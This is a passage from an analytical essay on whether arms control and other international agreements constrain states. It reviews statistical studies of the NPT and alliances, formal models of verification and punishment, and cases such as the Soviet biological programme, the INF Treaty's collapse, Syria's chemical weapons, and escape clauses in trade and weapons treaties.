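The NPT has the longest statistical record of any arms control agreement, and the results conflict. For a 2016 article, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu collected 13 quantitative studies of whether the treaty reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. They counted six that associated membership with less proliferation and seven that found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS.

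Fuhrmann and Lupu then tried to account for selection. They used each government's record of joining treaties to estimate how willing it was to accept such commitments, and compared states of similar willingness. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than simply comparing members with non-members, but a general willingness to join treaties may be a poor indicator of whether a government wants a bomb.

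Pressure from an ally can also lead a state both to join a treaty and to restrain itself. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, when the United States was pressing it to give up a secret nuclear weapons programme. A dataset would show that South Korea joined the treaty and then stopped its weapons work, even if US threats caused both.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* sets out the case for the treaty, which is that only North Korea has withdrawn and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Optimists credit the information from inspections and support for the treaty within member states. But most members never tried to build a bomb, so the few that did, such as Iraq before 1991, are better evidence of whether the treaty changes what states do.

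More data will not easily solve the problem, because nearly every state has now joined. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, all have nuclear weapons and make a poor comparison group for the rest of the world. Simmons notes that non-members can also absorb a treaty's norms, in which case comparing them with members understates its effect. A member's restraint may also depend on its neighbours' membership. If Brazil forgoes nuclear weapons partly because Argentina does, the treaty's main effect is on the region, and a study that treats each country as a separate case will miss it.

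### Promises that war puts to the test

Military alliances allow a more direct test, because a war shows whether an ally does what it promised. Brett Ashley Leeds and two colleagues found in 2000 that, between 1816 and 1944, states honoured their alliance promises about 75 per cent of the time when a war triggered them. Earlier research had suggested that only about a quarter of allies fought alongside a partner at war, but it included wars in which they had not promised to help, since many alliances cover only a particular enemy or region.

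In a 2003 article, Leeds found that states were more likely to violate an agreement if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed it. Major powers and non-democracies were also less reliable. This is some of the best evidence on what happens when interests shift after an agreement, and it supports what realists say about power and what liberals who focus on domestic politics say about institutions.

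In a 2018 article, Molly Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the record to 2003 and found a much lower rate. States honoured their commitments about 50 per cent of the time overall, 66 per cent before 1945 and 22 per cent afterwards. For defence pacts, in which states promise to help an ally under attack, the rate over the whole period was about 41 per cent.

Attackers choose their targets, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that alliances became worthless. Suppose that allies would honour 900 of 1,000 alliances and break the other 100, and that attackers can partly tell which is which. They attack 5 per cent of the states with reliable alliances and 50 per cent of those with unreliable ones. Allies then honour 45 of the 95 alliances under attack, a recorded rate of 47 per cent, although they would have honoured 90 per cent of all 1,000. If attackers after 1945 became better at avoiding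 states with reliable alliances, such as those backed by nuclear weapons, the recorded rate would fall for that reason alone.

Selection makes promises look weaker than they are in this example, but stronger than they are in the treaty studies, so neither the 75 per cent nor the 22 per cent is a good estimate of how often states would keep a burdensome promise. Alliances also differ from arms control because an ally has to act, usually in public and at the risk of its soldiers' lives, while a party to an arms limit has to refrain from something it might do in secret.

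### Treaties across all fields

The broadest review is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. It gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, the conduct of war, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature within negotiators' control that seemed able to improve results in the other fields.

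Article VIII, the case scholars have studied most closely, is a financial rule, and treaties tend to work in finance. An effect of 6 or even 27 points in finance is not a reason to expect the same from a limit on missiles.

The review also leaves out much of what matters for security. It covers only statistical evaluations and so excludes the archival histories that supply most of what scholars know about arms control. A treaty between two rivals gives a statistician almost nothing to compare, so statistical research rarely covers the agreements that limited American and Soviet missiles. A treaty can also miss its larger aim even when its members comply. They may fully observe a ban on one weapon, for example, without the war becoming any less deadly.

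### What would settle the question

Each school can find support in these studies. Realists can cite the large share of apparent compliance that selection explains, and the alliances that failed after power shifted. Institutionalists can cite the link between depth and enforcement, and the finding by Hoffman and colleagues on enforcement mechanisms. Constructivists can reply that the same study found that successful treaties worked more through socialisation and norms than through slow legal processes. These studies don't provide a reliable figure for how far a treaty restrains a state that has come to regret signing it.

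Von Stein concluded that if the conditions that led a state to sign Article VIII change, its commitment seems to have little constraining power. Simmons and Hopkins, by contrast, expected signatories to resist temptation more than other states in the same position. The most useful evidence would come from comparing members whose original reasons for joining had disappeared with non-members that went through the same change. If the members still held back more often, and nobody was paying or threatening them, the agreement itself would be the most likely cause.

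For treaties between two rivals, archives may be more useful than statistics. Historians can compare the forces each government planned before it signed with those it later built, and search private records for evidence that officials dropped a project because of the treaty. Sceptics need to make the same comparison, because a list of disappointing treaties, such as Dodge's, does not show what America's enemies would have built without them. The plans can mislead, though, because a government that expects to negotiate has a reason to plan for more weapons than it wants.

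## Can secret violations be detected and punished?

A government that wants to break an arms agreement in secret has to weigh its chance of getting caught and the consequences if it is. Treaty statistics are little help in estimating either, because they leave out undetected violations. Formal models and histories of known violations are more useful, though the histories leave out undetected violations too.

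Catching a violator requires gathering evidence and deciding what it means. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, the arms control specialist Edward Ifft calls the first step "monitoring" and the second a political judgement. Inspectors may report an "ambiguity", but they usually leave it to governments to decide whether it is a violation.

### When a deal can work without inspections

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so often refuse to let inspectors in. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could in principle save the money by agreeing on the outcome that a race would produce. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating, but inspections can dispel that fear.

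In the model, state B might arm and state A watches for it. In each period, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes a costly action to stop B, such as invading, imposing sanctions or building weapons of its own. If B accepts the offer, it then decides whether to invest secretly in arms. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, B reveals its new strength to bargain harder. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ. In an arms control deal, B does not arm, and A rewards it with better offers.

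Without inspections, τ depends on A's own spies, satellites and intercepted messages. A deal then holds if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The right side is what B expects to gain by trying to arm. W is its value once armed, V is its value if A punishes it, and δ is the weight it gives to the next period. The left side is what B expects to lose. S is the surplus from the deal, the value the two states save by avoiding arms and conflict. A can offer B at most S as a reward. B loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

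Suppose the disputed goods are worth 1 per period and δ = 0.9, which makes them worth 10 in total. Let λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, S = 1, W = 8 and V = 2.7. The right side is then −0.1 + 0.09 × 5.3 = 0.377, and the left side is 0.09 + 0.81τ. B therefore complies only if τ, the chance that A notices a failed attempt, is at least about 0.35. If A would notice only one failed attempt in five, the left side is 0.252 and B cheats, but if A would notice half of them, it is 0.495 and B complies.

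An agreement needs more monitoring when states can arm faster or would gain a greater military advantage by arming. Coe and Vaynman infer that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. Warships are easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons because they are large and don't resemble anything civilians use.

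### The transparency–security trade-off

If A's own intelligence is too weak, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or reporting on its activities. Coe and Vaynman show that if this openness revealed only whether B was arming, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see any arming as soon as it began and could respond at least as well as it could without a deal. A deal would also save both states the cost of an arms race.

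This result is more optimistic than that of the repeated game with a lasting advantage, where monitoring could not keep a state compliant once the chance of such an advantage reached one half. In that game, a violator always profits for at least one round. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the periods are short and a single attempt rarely succeeds, so A usually catches B before B has gained anything. The result depends on that assumption. If λ were 0.5 and the other figures stayed the same, B would cheat even if detection were certain, because the right side would be about 2.3 and the left side only 0.9.

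Inspections usually reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. This improves the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict, so it may then prefer to attack or rearm rather than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman point out in their article's online appendix that this gives the other state a reason to keep inspectors out even when everyone already knows that it is arming.

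An agreement with inspections therefore has to meet a second condition:

1 + δW_A − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W_A is what A would get from a conflict with B after B has opened itself to inspection, and V is what B gets from a conflict after expelling the inspectors. The left side is the combined value of each state's best alternative to the deal. B's best alternative is to expel the inspectors and arm. The right side is the total value to be divided. If the left side is larger, no division satisfies both states.

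In the example, A's value from conflict is 6.3 before any inspections, and the second condition caps it at about 6.88. Suppose A detects 20 per cent of failed attempts on its own, and that inspections lower B's value from conflict by as much as they raise A's. The table shows how the range of workable deals shrinks as inspections reveal more.

| Value shifted from B to A for each 0.1 added to τ | Lowest τ that deters B | Highest τ that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
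|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.49 | Yes, in a narrow range |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.35 | No |

The lowest τ also rises, because a stronger A will concede less to B, which makes arming more attractive by comparison.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what else is near the inspected site. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, requires visits to a few large plants. A ban on turning that material into weapons could require visits to many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as tests of ordinary explosives. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no easy access to military bases, where inspectors could have identified targets for a future attack.

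### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and created an inspectorate, UNSCOM, to verify that it complied. American intelligence could not verify this alone. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

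The United States was meanwhile helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The sites that mattered most for disarmament were also the most dangerous for Saddam to open. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. Nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved such places, and on captured tapes Saddam's officials discuss the risk to the regime.

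Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. The claim about inspections is persuasive, but the claim about war is doubtful, because from 1998 American law made Saddam's removal official policy, and proof of disarmament might not have satisfied a government that wanted him gone for other reasons.

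Between the world wars, governments limited battleships, which spies could count from outside, but not armies or air forces. A factory that built airliners could soon build bombers, so limits on aircraft needed inspectors. Inspection was feasible, since Allied officials had checked Germany's disarmament after 1919. France wanted similar inspections under any general agreement. Britain refused because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which a minister called "the bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have doubted Britain's promise in the 1925 Locarno treaty to help defend it against Germany.

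The superpowers faced the same difficulty. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks produced an agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by 1972 let each side count the other's missile silos.

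Satellites could not reliably track the mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. In the second round, which led to the treaty in 1987, the two sides agreed on narrower inspections. One proposal was for a sensor at a missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

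These three rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off has affected much arming. But they are not a random sample, and a government that dislikes an agreement can use spying as an excuse.

Nancy Gallagher and other scholars of verification thought that domestic politics was the greater obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are so hard to satisfy because the trade-off leads the other side to refuse the inspections these opponents demand. This explains opponents who would accept a well-monitored treaty, but others object to any limit and will keep raising their demands. The INF case also gives Gallagher some support, since the risk from inspections changed less than Soviet leaders' opinion of the generals who warned about it. The leaders dropped their resistance to inspections partly because they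 decided that the generals were protecting themselves from embarrassment.

### Iklé's question

The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He followed it in January 1961 with an article in *Foreign Affairs*, "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his warning that a violator may think it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

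Iklé distinguished military responses that restore the situation that existed before the agreement from those that punish the violator. He argued that restoration is a weak deterrent, because a violator gains if its cheating goes unnoticed and only returns to where it started if it is caught. Punishment has to leave the violator worse off than it would have been without an agreement, so the injured state must accept higher military spending and a more dangerous rivalry. He doubted that governments would do this, partly because they often have other policies they don't want to put at risk.

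Suppose that, in the model, A responds to only a fraction *r* of the attempts it detects, so that τ becomes τ*r*. If A detects half of B's failed attempts, it must respond to at least 71 per cent of those it detects, or B will cheat. Even if A detected every attempt, B would cheat if it thought the chance of a response was below about 35 per cent.

### The Soviet biological programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The work was easy to disguise because a laboratory that studies anthrax for a vaccine looks much like one that studies it for a weapon.

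The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk gave other governments reason to suspect a violation, but little happened to the Soviet Union as a result. The United States raised the matter in 1980, and Moscow denied any violation. The Biological Weapons Convention allows parties to complain to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force, as EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning's *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement* explains. But the Soviet Union had a veto there, and no party filed a complaint about Sverdlovsk.

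American credibility was also a problem. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxic "yellow rain" in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to prove it. Roberts writes that many American allies concluded they could not trust Washington to get its evidence right.

Western governments learned much more in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. They pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, mostly in private, while they also wanted his cooperation on Germany and nuclear arms. Iklé had expected this kind of caution. After Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

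The United States could not restore the old balance either. It had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and had no wish to rebuild its arsenal. This helps explain why it signed a treaty it could not monitor, which is otherwise hard to reconcile with Coe and Vaynman's model. The treaty was shallow for the United States, and a broken promise harmed it less than it would have harmed a state that wanted the weapons.

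The Soviet germ weapons programme fits the realist expectation that states cheat when the military gain is large and detection is slow. Institutionalists also expect cheating under a treaty with no inspections, so the case does not count against them. Constructivists have more difficulty explaining it, because the norm against germ weapons was strong enough that Moscow lied about its programme for two decades, but it did not stop the work.

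### The 9M729 missile and the end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty was much better monitored at first. It banned all nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the parties destroyed more than 2,600 of them. But its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and each side then relied on its own intelligence.

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a US briefing from late 2018, gives the fullest public account of the alleged violation. Coats said that Russia probably began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. The treaty let a party test a missile to more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. By Coats's account, Russia used this exception to hide its violation. It tested the 9M729 to well over 500 kilometres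 from a fixed launcher, then to less than 500 from a mobile one. Each kind of test could appear legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile of banned range.

American intelligence noticed suspicious Russian activity as early as 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The Obama administration began telling members of Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of violating the treaty in July 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggests that the six-year delay arose either because American analysts disagreed for a long time about what the missile could do or because the early tests stayed below 500 kilometres. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) says the way Russia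 divided its tests may also partly explain why Washington did not publish clear proof sooner.

Russia denied the accusations, made its own and asked for more information. Coats believed Russia made these requests to learn how the United States had found out. An accuser therefore also faces a trade-off, because the proof that would convince other governments may show the violator how to hide the next violation better. When the United States published the missile's name in late 2017, Russia admitted the missile existed but said its maximum range was less than 480 kilometres.

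The treaty's commission met in November 2016 and again in December 2017 without making progress. Between the two meetings, Russia began to deploy the missile. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced economic measures against those who helped make it, and also announced research on an American missile of the same kind. The treaty allowed such research but not testing. Defence secretary James Mattis had told the Senate early that year that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage", which helps to explain the lack of urgency.

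In October 2018 President Trump said that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, citing the Russian violation and China's missiles, which the treaty did not cover. At a last meeting in January 2019, Russia offered to display the 9M729 missile in return for proof that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. The United States replied that a display would not show how far the missile could fly, and insisted that Russia destroy it. Both countries suspended the treaty on 2 February, and it ended on 2 August 2019.

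The first substantial countermeasure came nine years after the first suspicion, longer than the six-year lag at which the moderately patient government in the repeated game would still comply. The final response was also the kind Iklé thought too weak. Coats said that Russia wanted to escape the limits while the United States remained bound by them. When the United States left the treaty, Russia no longer benefited from American restraint, but it could now legally build the missile.

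Most of this account comes from the American government, which had an interest in justifying its exit. NATO's other members accepted the charge, but the evidence on the missile's range remains secret. If the charge is right, the case again supports the realist view, though institutionalists can point out that the violation followed the end of inspections. Constructivists can cite Russia's efforts to make each test look legal, but these only delayed the response.

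### Syria's chemical weapons

In Syria, by contrast, investigators publicly identified the violator but could not get the Security Council to act. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. President Obama threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention under a plan negotiated by Russia and the United States. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and had shipped them out by mid-2014.

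Syria's government kept some of its capability and went on using chemical weapons. A joint team from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, held it responsible for chlorine attacks on several towns in 2014 and 2015. The team also blamed it for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people. Chlorine is hard to control because many industries need it. Possessing it does not prove a violation, so investigators had to show how Syria used it.

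The Security Council promised in 2013 to act if Syria broke its commitments, but in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions. In April Russia blocked a resolution on Khan Shaykhun, and later that year it used its veto to end the joint team's mandate. The United States struck a Syrian air base in April 2017, and struck again with Britain and France a year later after another attack.

The OPCW's members could act more freely, because none of them has a veto. In 2018 they voted to let the organisation itself name those responsible for chemical attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step made Bashar al-Assad's government give up what it had hidden. After rebels overthrew him in December 2024, the new authorities promised to help the OPCW find and destroy the rest.

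Realists would expect Syria to give up most of its arsenal under the threat of force in 2013, and a powerful ally to then protect it from the Security Council, as happened. Institutionalists are right that the investigations provided reliable information, but that information did not lead to a penalty large enough to change Syria's behaviour. The votes in the OPCW are the best evidence for the constructivists. Most members faced no threat from Syria's weapons, yet they extended the organisation's powers to defend the rule against chemical weapons.

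### When punishment follows

The size of a violation and who committed it explain much of the difference between these responses. The same pattern appears in other cases under the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties.

| Violation | Size and violator | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's secret nuclear programme, uncovered in 1991 | Large; a defeated state with no protector on the Security Council | Forced disarmament, inspections and sanctions |
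| South Korea's undeclared nuclear experiments, disclosed in 2004 | Small; an American ally | The nuclear inspectorate's board expressed concern and closed the matter |
| Missed deadlines for destroying chemical weapons, 2012 | Delay only; the United States, Russia and Libya | New timetables and regular reports |
| Soviet biological weapons | Large; a permanent member of the Council | Diplomatic protests, private pressure and site visits |
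| Syria's chemical attacks after 2013 | Large; a Russian ally | Vetoes in the Council, air strikes outside it |

Small breaches led to discussion and help, much as the managerial school recommends, even where the treaty allowed harsher measures. For large breaches, governments tended to follow the treaty's formal procedure, but this leads to the Security Council, where the five permanent members can protect themselves and their friends. Punishment through the Council is therefore realistic only for a serious violator without such a protector. Iraq in 1991 was unusual because it had just lost a war to a coalition that the Council had authorised.

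States also have little reason to punish cheating that does not threaten them. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. New Paradigms Forum's *Learning from the NPT Regime's Challenges* argues that the difficulty of acting together has also made governments less willing to admit that a violation exists.

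In 2001, Roberts found few examples of a serious violator returning to compliance without a change of regime. Syria has since fit this pattern. Iraq, which he counted as a failure, was an exception because it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, while Saddam was still in power. Sanctions and inspections had apparently worked, but nobody outside Iraq could be sure, and the United States went to war to remove weapons that no longer existed.

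### What would separate the explanations

Realists and institutionalists both expect cheating where detection is slow and punishment unlikely, so the Soviet and Russian cases don't show which theory is right. A better test would be a case in which a state cheated even though its rival could detect the violation quickly and respond forcefully. Such a case would count against institutionalists.

Russian archives could show why officials approved the 9M729 missile. If they approved it because inspections had stopped, monitoring had been restraining them. President Putin complained publicly in 2007 that Russia's neighbours were acquiring missiles that the treaty denied to Russia. If that was the reason, the officials' interests had shifted and inspections might only have delayed the decision.

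Coe and Vaynman's theory needs testing on more than three rivalries. Scholars could list failed and successful negotiations and estimate, without looking at the outcome, how many other secrets each proposed inspection would have exposed. If the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets is the main obstacle, talks should have failed mostly where inspections were necessary and the secrets valuable. Failures where satellites could have verified compliance, or where inspectors would have learned little else, would suggest that the obstacle was domestic politics or a dispute over the terms.

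## Do exceptions help agreements last or let states avoid their duties?

Punishing a violation is slow and uncertain, so negotiators often give states a lawful way to depart from a rule. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) reports that, in a sample of international agreements, 19 per cent had an escape clause and 70 per cent had a withdrawal clause. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no escape clause, withdrawal clause or fixed end date.

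An exception may save an agreement by helping a government get through a bad year, but it may also let the government do what it wanted to do anyway. Much depends on what a government must give up to use the exception and who decides whether its conditions are met.

### The price of an escape clause

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two governments that have agreed to keep their tariffs low. Each year, the governments face domestic pressure that neither can predict, for example when a surge of imports threatens an industry. A government can comply, break the agreement and lose all future cooperation, or use the escape clause and accept a penalty, such as compensating the other state. If it accepts the penalty, it can return to the agreement the next year with its reputation intact.

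Suppose that future cooperation is worth 3 to a government, and that after a shock it would lose 4 by complying this year. If it would lose 2 by invoking the exception clause, it does so, deviates for a year and then complies again. If it would lose 5 by invoking the clause, it leaves the agreement instead, because it then loses only the 3 from future cooperation.

| Price of using the clause | Ordinary year (compliance costs 1) | Bad year (compliance costs 4) |
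|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| 2 | Complies | Uses the clause, then returns |
| 5 | Complies | Leaves the agreement |

If future cooperation were worth 6, a government facing the price of 5 would comply even in the bad year, because complying would be the least harmful of its three options. A high price is therefore safe only when states value the agreement highly. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that negotiators should set a moderate price. A state that wants the others to keep cooperating will pay it voluntarily and in public, so no court has to collect it.

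They also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to conclude. Fearon had shown that states bargain harder over terms they expect to last, and an escape clause makes the terms less final. Fixed end dates may serve a similar purpose. Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) found that states use end dates more often when the future is less certain.

Trade law gives the theory some support. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a state that used the main escape clause, Article XIX, owed compensation to the exporters it hurt. States used it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the rules against unfairly cheap imports, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onward.

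But compensation came to play a trivial role under Article XIX, according to a finding by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc that Helfer cites in *Flexibility in International Agreements*. Members relied instead on review, in which a state had to show that its situation met stated criteria and others could challenge the claim. Other members challenged the United States' claim when it imposed emergency steel tariffs in 2002.

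Requiring compensation for using an exception burdens honest and dishonest states equally, while review can penalise dishonest states more. If reviewers reject 10 per cent of honest claims and 70 per cent of false ones, and each rejection carries a penalty of 5, the average penalty is 0.5 for an honest claim and 3.5 for a false one. A government in a bad year can therefore use the exception with little expected penalty, while one under ordinary pressure does better to comply.

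### Clauses that let the user decide

A self-judging clause lets the state that uses it decide whether the conditions hold. No reviewer can reject a false claim, so using the clause carries no legal penalty, and the state uses it even in an ordinary year, as in the first row of the table. Helfer adds that states that expect others to do this have less reason to invest in complying themselves.

Voters and courts can still deter governments from misusing exceptions. Some human rights treaties let governments suspend certain rights in an emergency. Helfer describes a study he wrote with Emilie Hafner-Burton and Christopher Fariss on how governments used these clauses between 1976 and 2007. Stable democracies with strong courts used them most, and usually said which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments that voters and judges could not hold to account generally gave no such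 information and kept suspensions in place for years.

These findings suggest some signs that separate good-faith from opportunistic use of exceptions. A state acting in good faith invokes an exception after the kind of event the clause describes, and departs from the rule no further than the event requires. It gives notice, accepts review and returns to compliance when the event is over. No single sign is enough, since a real threat may last for decades and a dishonest government can give careful notice.

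Arms control treaties rarely let a state suspend its duties. Rosendorff and Milner think this is because arms control exposes leaders to fewer sudden domestic pressures than trade does. A simpler explanation is that a state can't fully undo a year of arming, because its engineers keep what they have learned about building a weapon, whereas it can restore a tariff to its old level. Most exceptions in weapons treaties permanently allow a particular use of a substance, so a rival can't wait for them to expire.

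### The security exception in trade law

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or be taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations". In 1975 Sweden used the article to limit imports of shoes, arguing that it would need its own shoe industry in a war. Few states followed its example over the next four decades, although using the article seemed to have no downside.

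The first ruling on Article XXI came in 2019. After the conflict between Russia and Ukraine began in 2014, Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to reach Central Asia, and Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to the panel's report, *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), Russia argued that the panel could only note that Russia had invoked the article. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also thought panels could not review the exception.

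The panel disagreed and decided for itself that an emergency existed. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019), it let Russia judge whether the measures were necessary, provided it acted in good faith, which required only that the measures were "not implausible" as protection for its security. Russia won under this low standard, although *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an analysis of the ruling, found obvious economic motives for the restrictions. The panel also declined to ask who had caused the emergency. Under the Vienna Convention, by contrast, a state can't rely on a change of circumstances that its own breach caused.

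In 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium from allies as well as rivals, citing national security. Defence secretary James Mattis had written that the armed forces needed only about 3 per cent of American production of each metal. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled for China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, finding no emergency that could justify the tariffs.

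The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to review a member's security decisions, and kept the tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed to a body that had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The rulings therefore never took effect. In 2025 the United States raised both tariffs to 50 per cent for most countries.

The European Union, Canada, China and others retaliated against the tariffs in 2018 without waiting for a ruling, and in 2023 a panel found that China's retaliation had also broken the rules. The retaliation was too weak to change American policy, and it added more tariffs outside the rules. An escape clause was supposed to prevent this by making a temporary departure from the rules acceptable to the other side.

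### Tear gas and the Moscow theatre siege

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes, which include "law enforcement including domestic riot control". A separate provision forbids using riot-control agents such as tear gas "as a method of warfare". Police may therefore fire tear gas at a crowd, but soldiers may not fire it into an enemy trench. The convention doesn't define law enforcement or say exactly which chemicals police may use.

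A US order of 1975 allows American forces to use riot-control agents in war for some defensive purposes, such as rescuing people or controlling prisoners. The Senate insisted on keeping the order when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, although many other countries read the convention's ban on using these agents in war more strictly.

In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like anaesthetics into the building before storming it, and about 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia treated the operation as law enforcement and did not tell the doctors treating the survivors exactly what it had used.

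Other members had ways to question this. Ifft explains that the convention's Executive Council can consider doubts about compliance, and that its conference of members must bring especially grave cases to the United Nations. The convention also mentions the International Court of Justice, though Dunworth notes in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (2019) that states have rarely tried to take weapons disputes there. No member responded to the siege by requesting a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest form of review. Most governments sympathised with Russia's aim of freeing the hostages, and few wanted a dispute.

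The members eventually narrowed the exception. In December 2021 they decided, by 85 votes to 10 with Russia opposed, that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. The decision did not punish Russia for 2002, but a government that repeated the tactic would find it much harder to call its actions lawful.

Russia has not relied on the exception in Ukraine. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used tear gas and a choking agent on the battlefield, and international inspectors later found tear gas in samples from the front. Russia denied the charge. The exception still helps a violator by letting it hold tear gas legally, as Syria could hold chlorine.

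### Fuel for submarines

The NPT doesn't forbid nuclear-powered submarines. Under their standard agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), members accept inspections, known as safeguards, of all their nuclear material, but Paragraph 14 lets a state remove material from inspection for a permitted military use such as naval propulsion.

The state must notify the agency, promise not to use the material in weapons, and agree with the agency on how much material it will remove and for how long. But the agency has no power to approve the military activity or to see classified details. Inspections resume when the material returns to civilian use. For half a century no state removed material this way, though Canada considered buying nuclear submarines in the 1980s.

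In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The United States plans to sell Australia the first of them in the early 2030s. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and analysts estimate that one reactor holds several hundred kilograms, enough for at least ten bombs. Australia has said that the reactors will arrive sealed and that it will neither enrich uranium nor reprocess the used fuel. It opened talks with the International Atomic Energy Agency about the arrangement years before any fuel was due to arrive.

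China calls the plan a breach of the treaty's purpose and wants all IAEA members to have a say. Its argument has little support in the agreement's text, which plainly allows for naval fuel, but its warning about precedent is stronger. Iran told the agency in 2018 that it intended to build naval reactors, and Brazil has sought its own arrangement for a submarine. Unlike Australia, both can enrich uranium, so either could keep its own material from inspectors.

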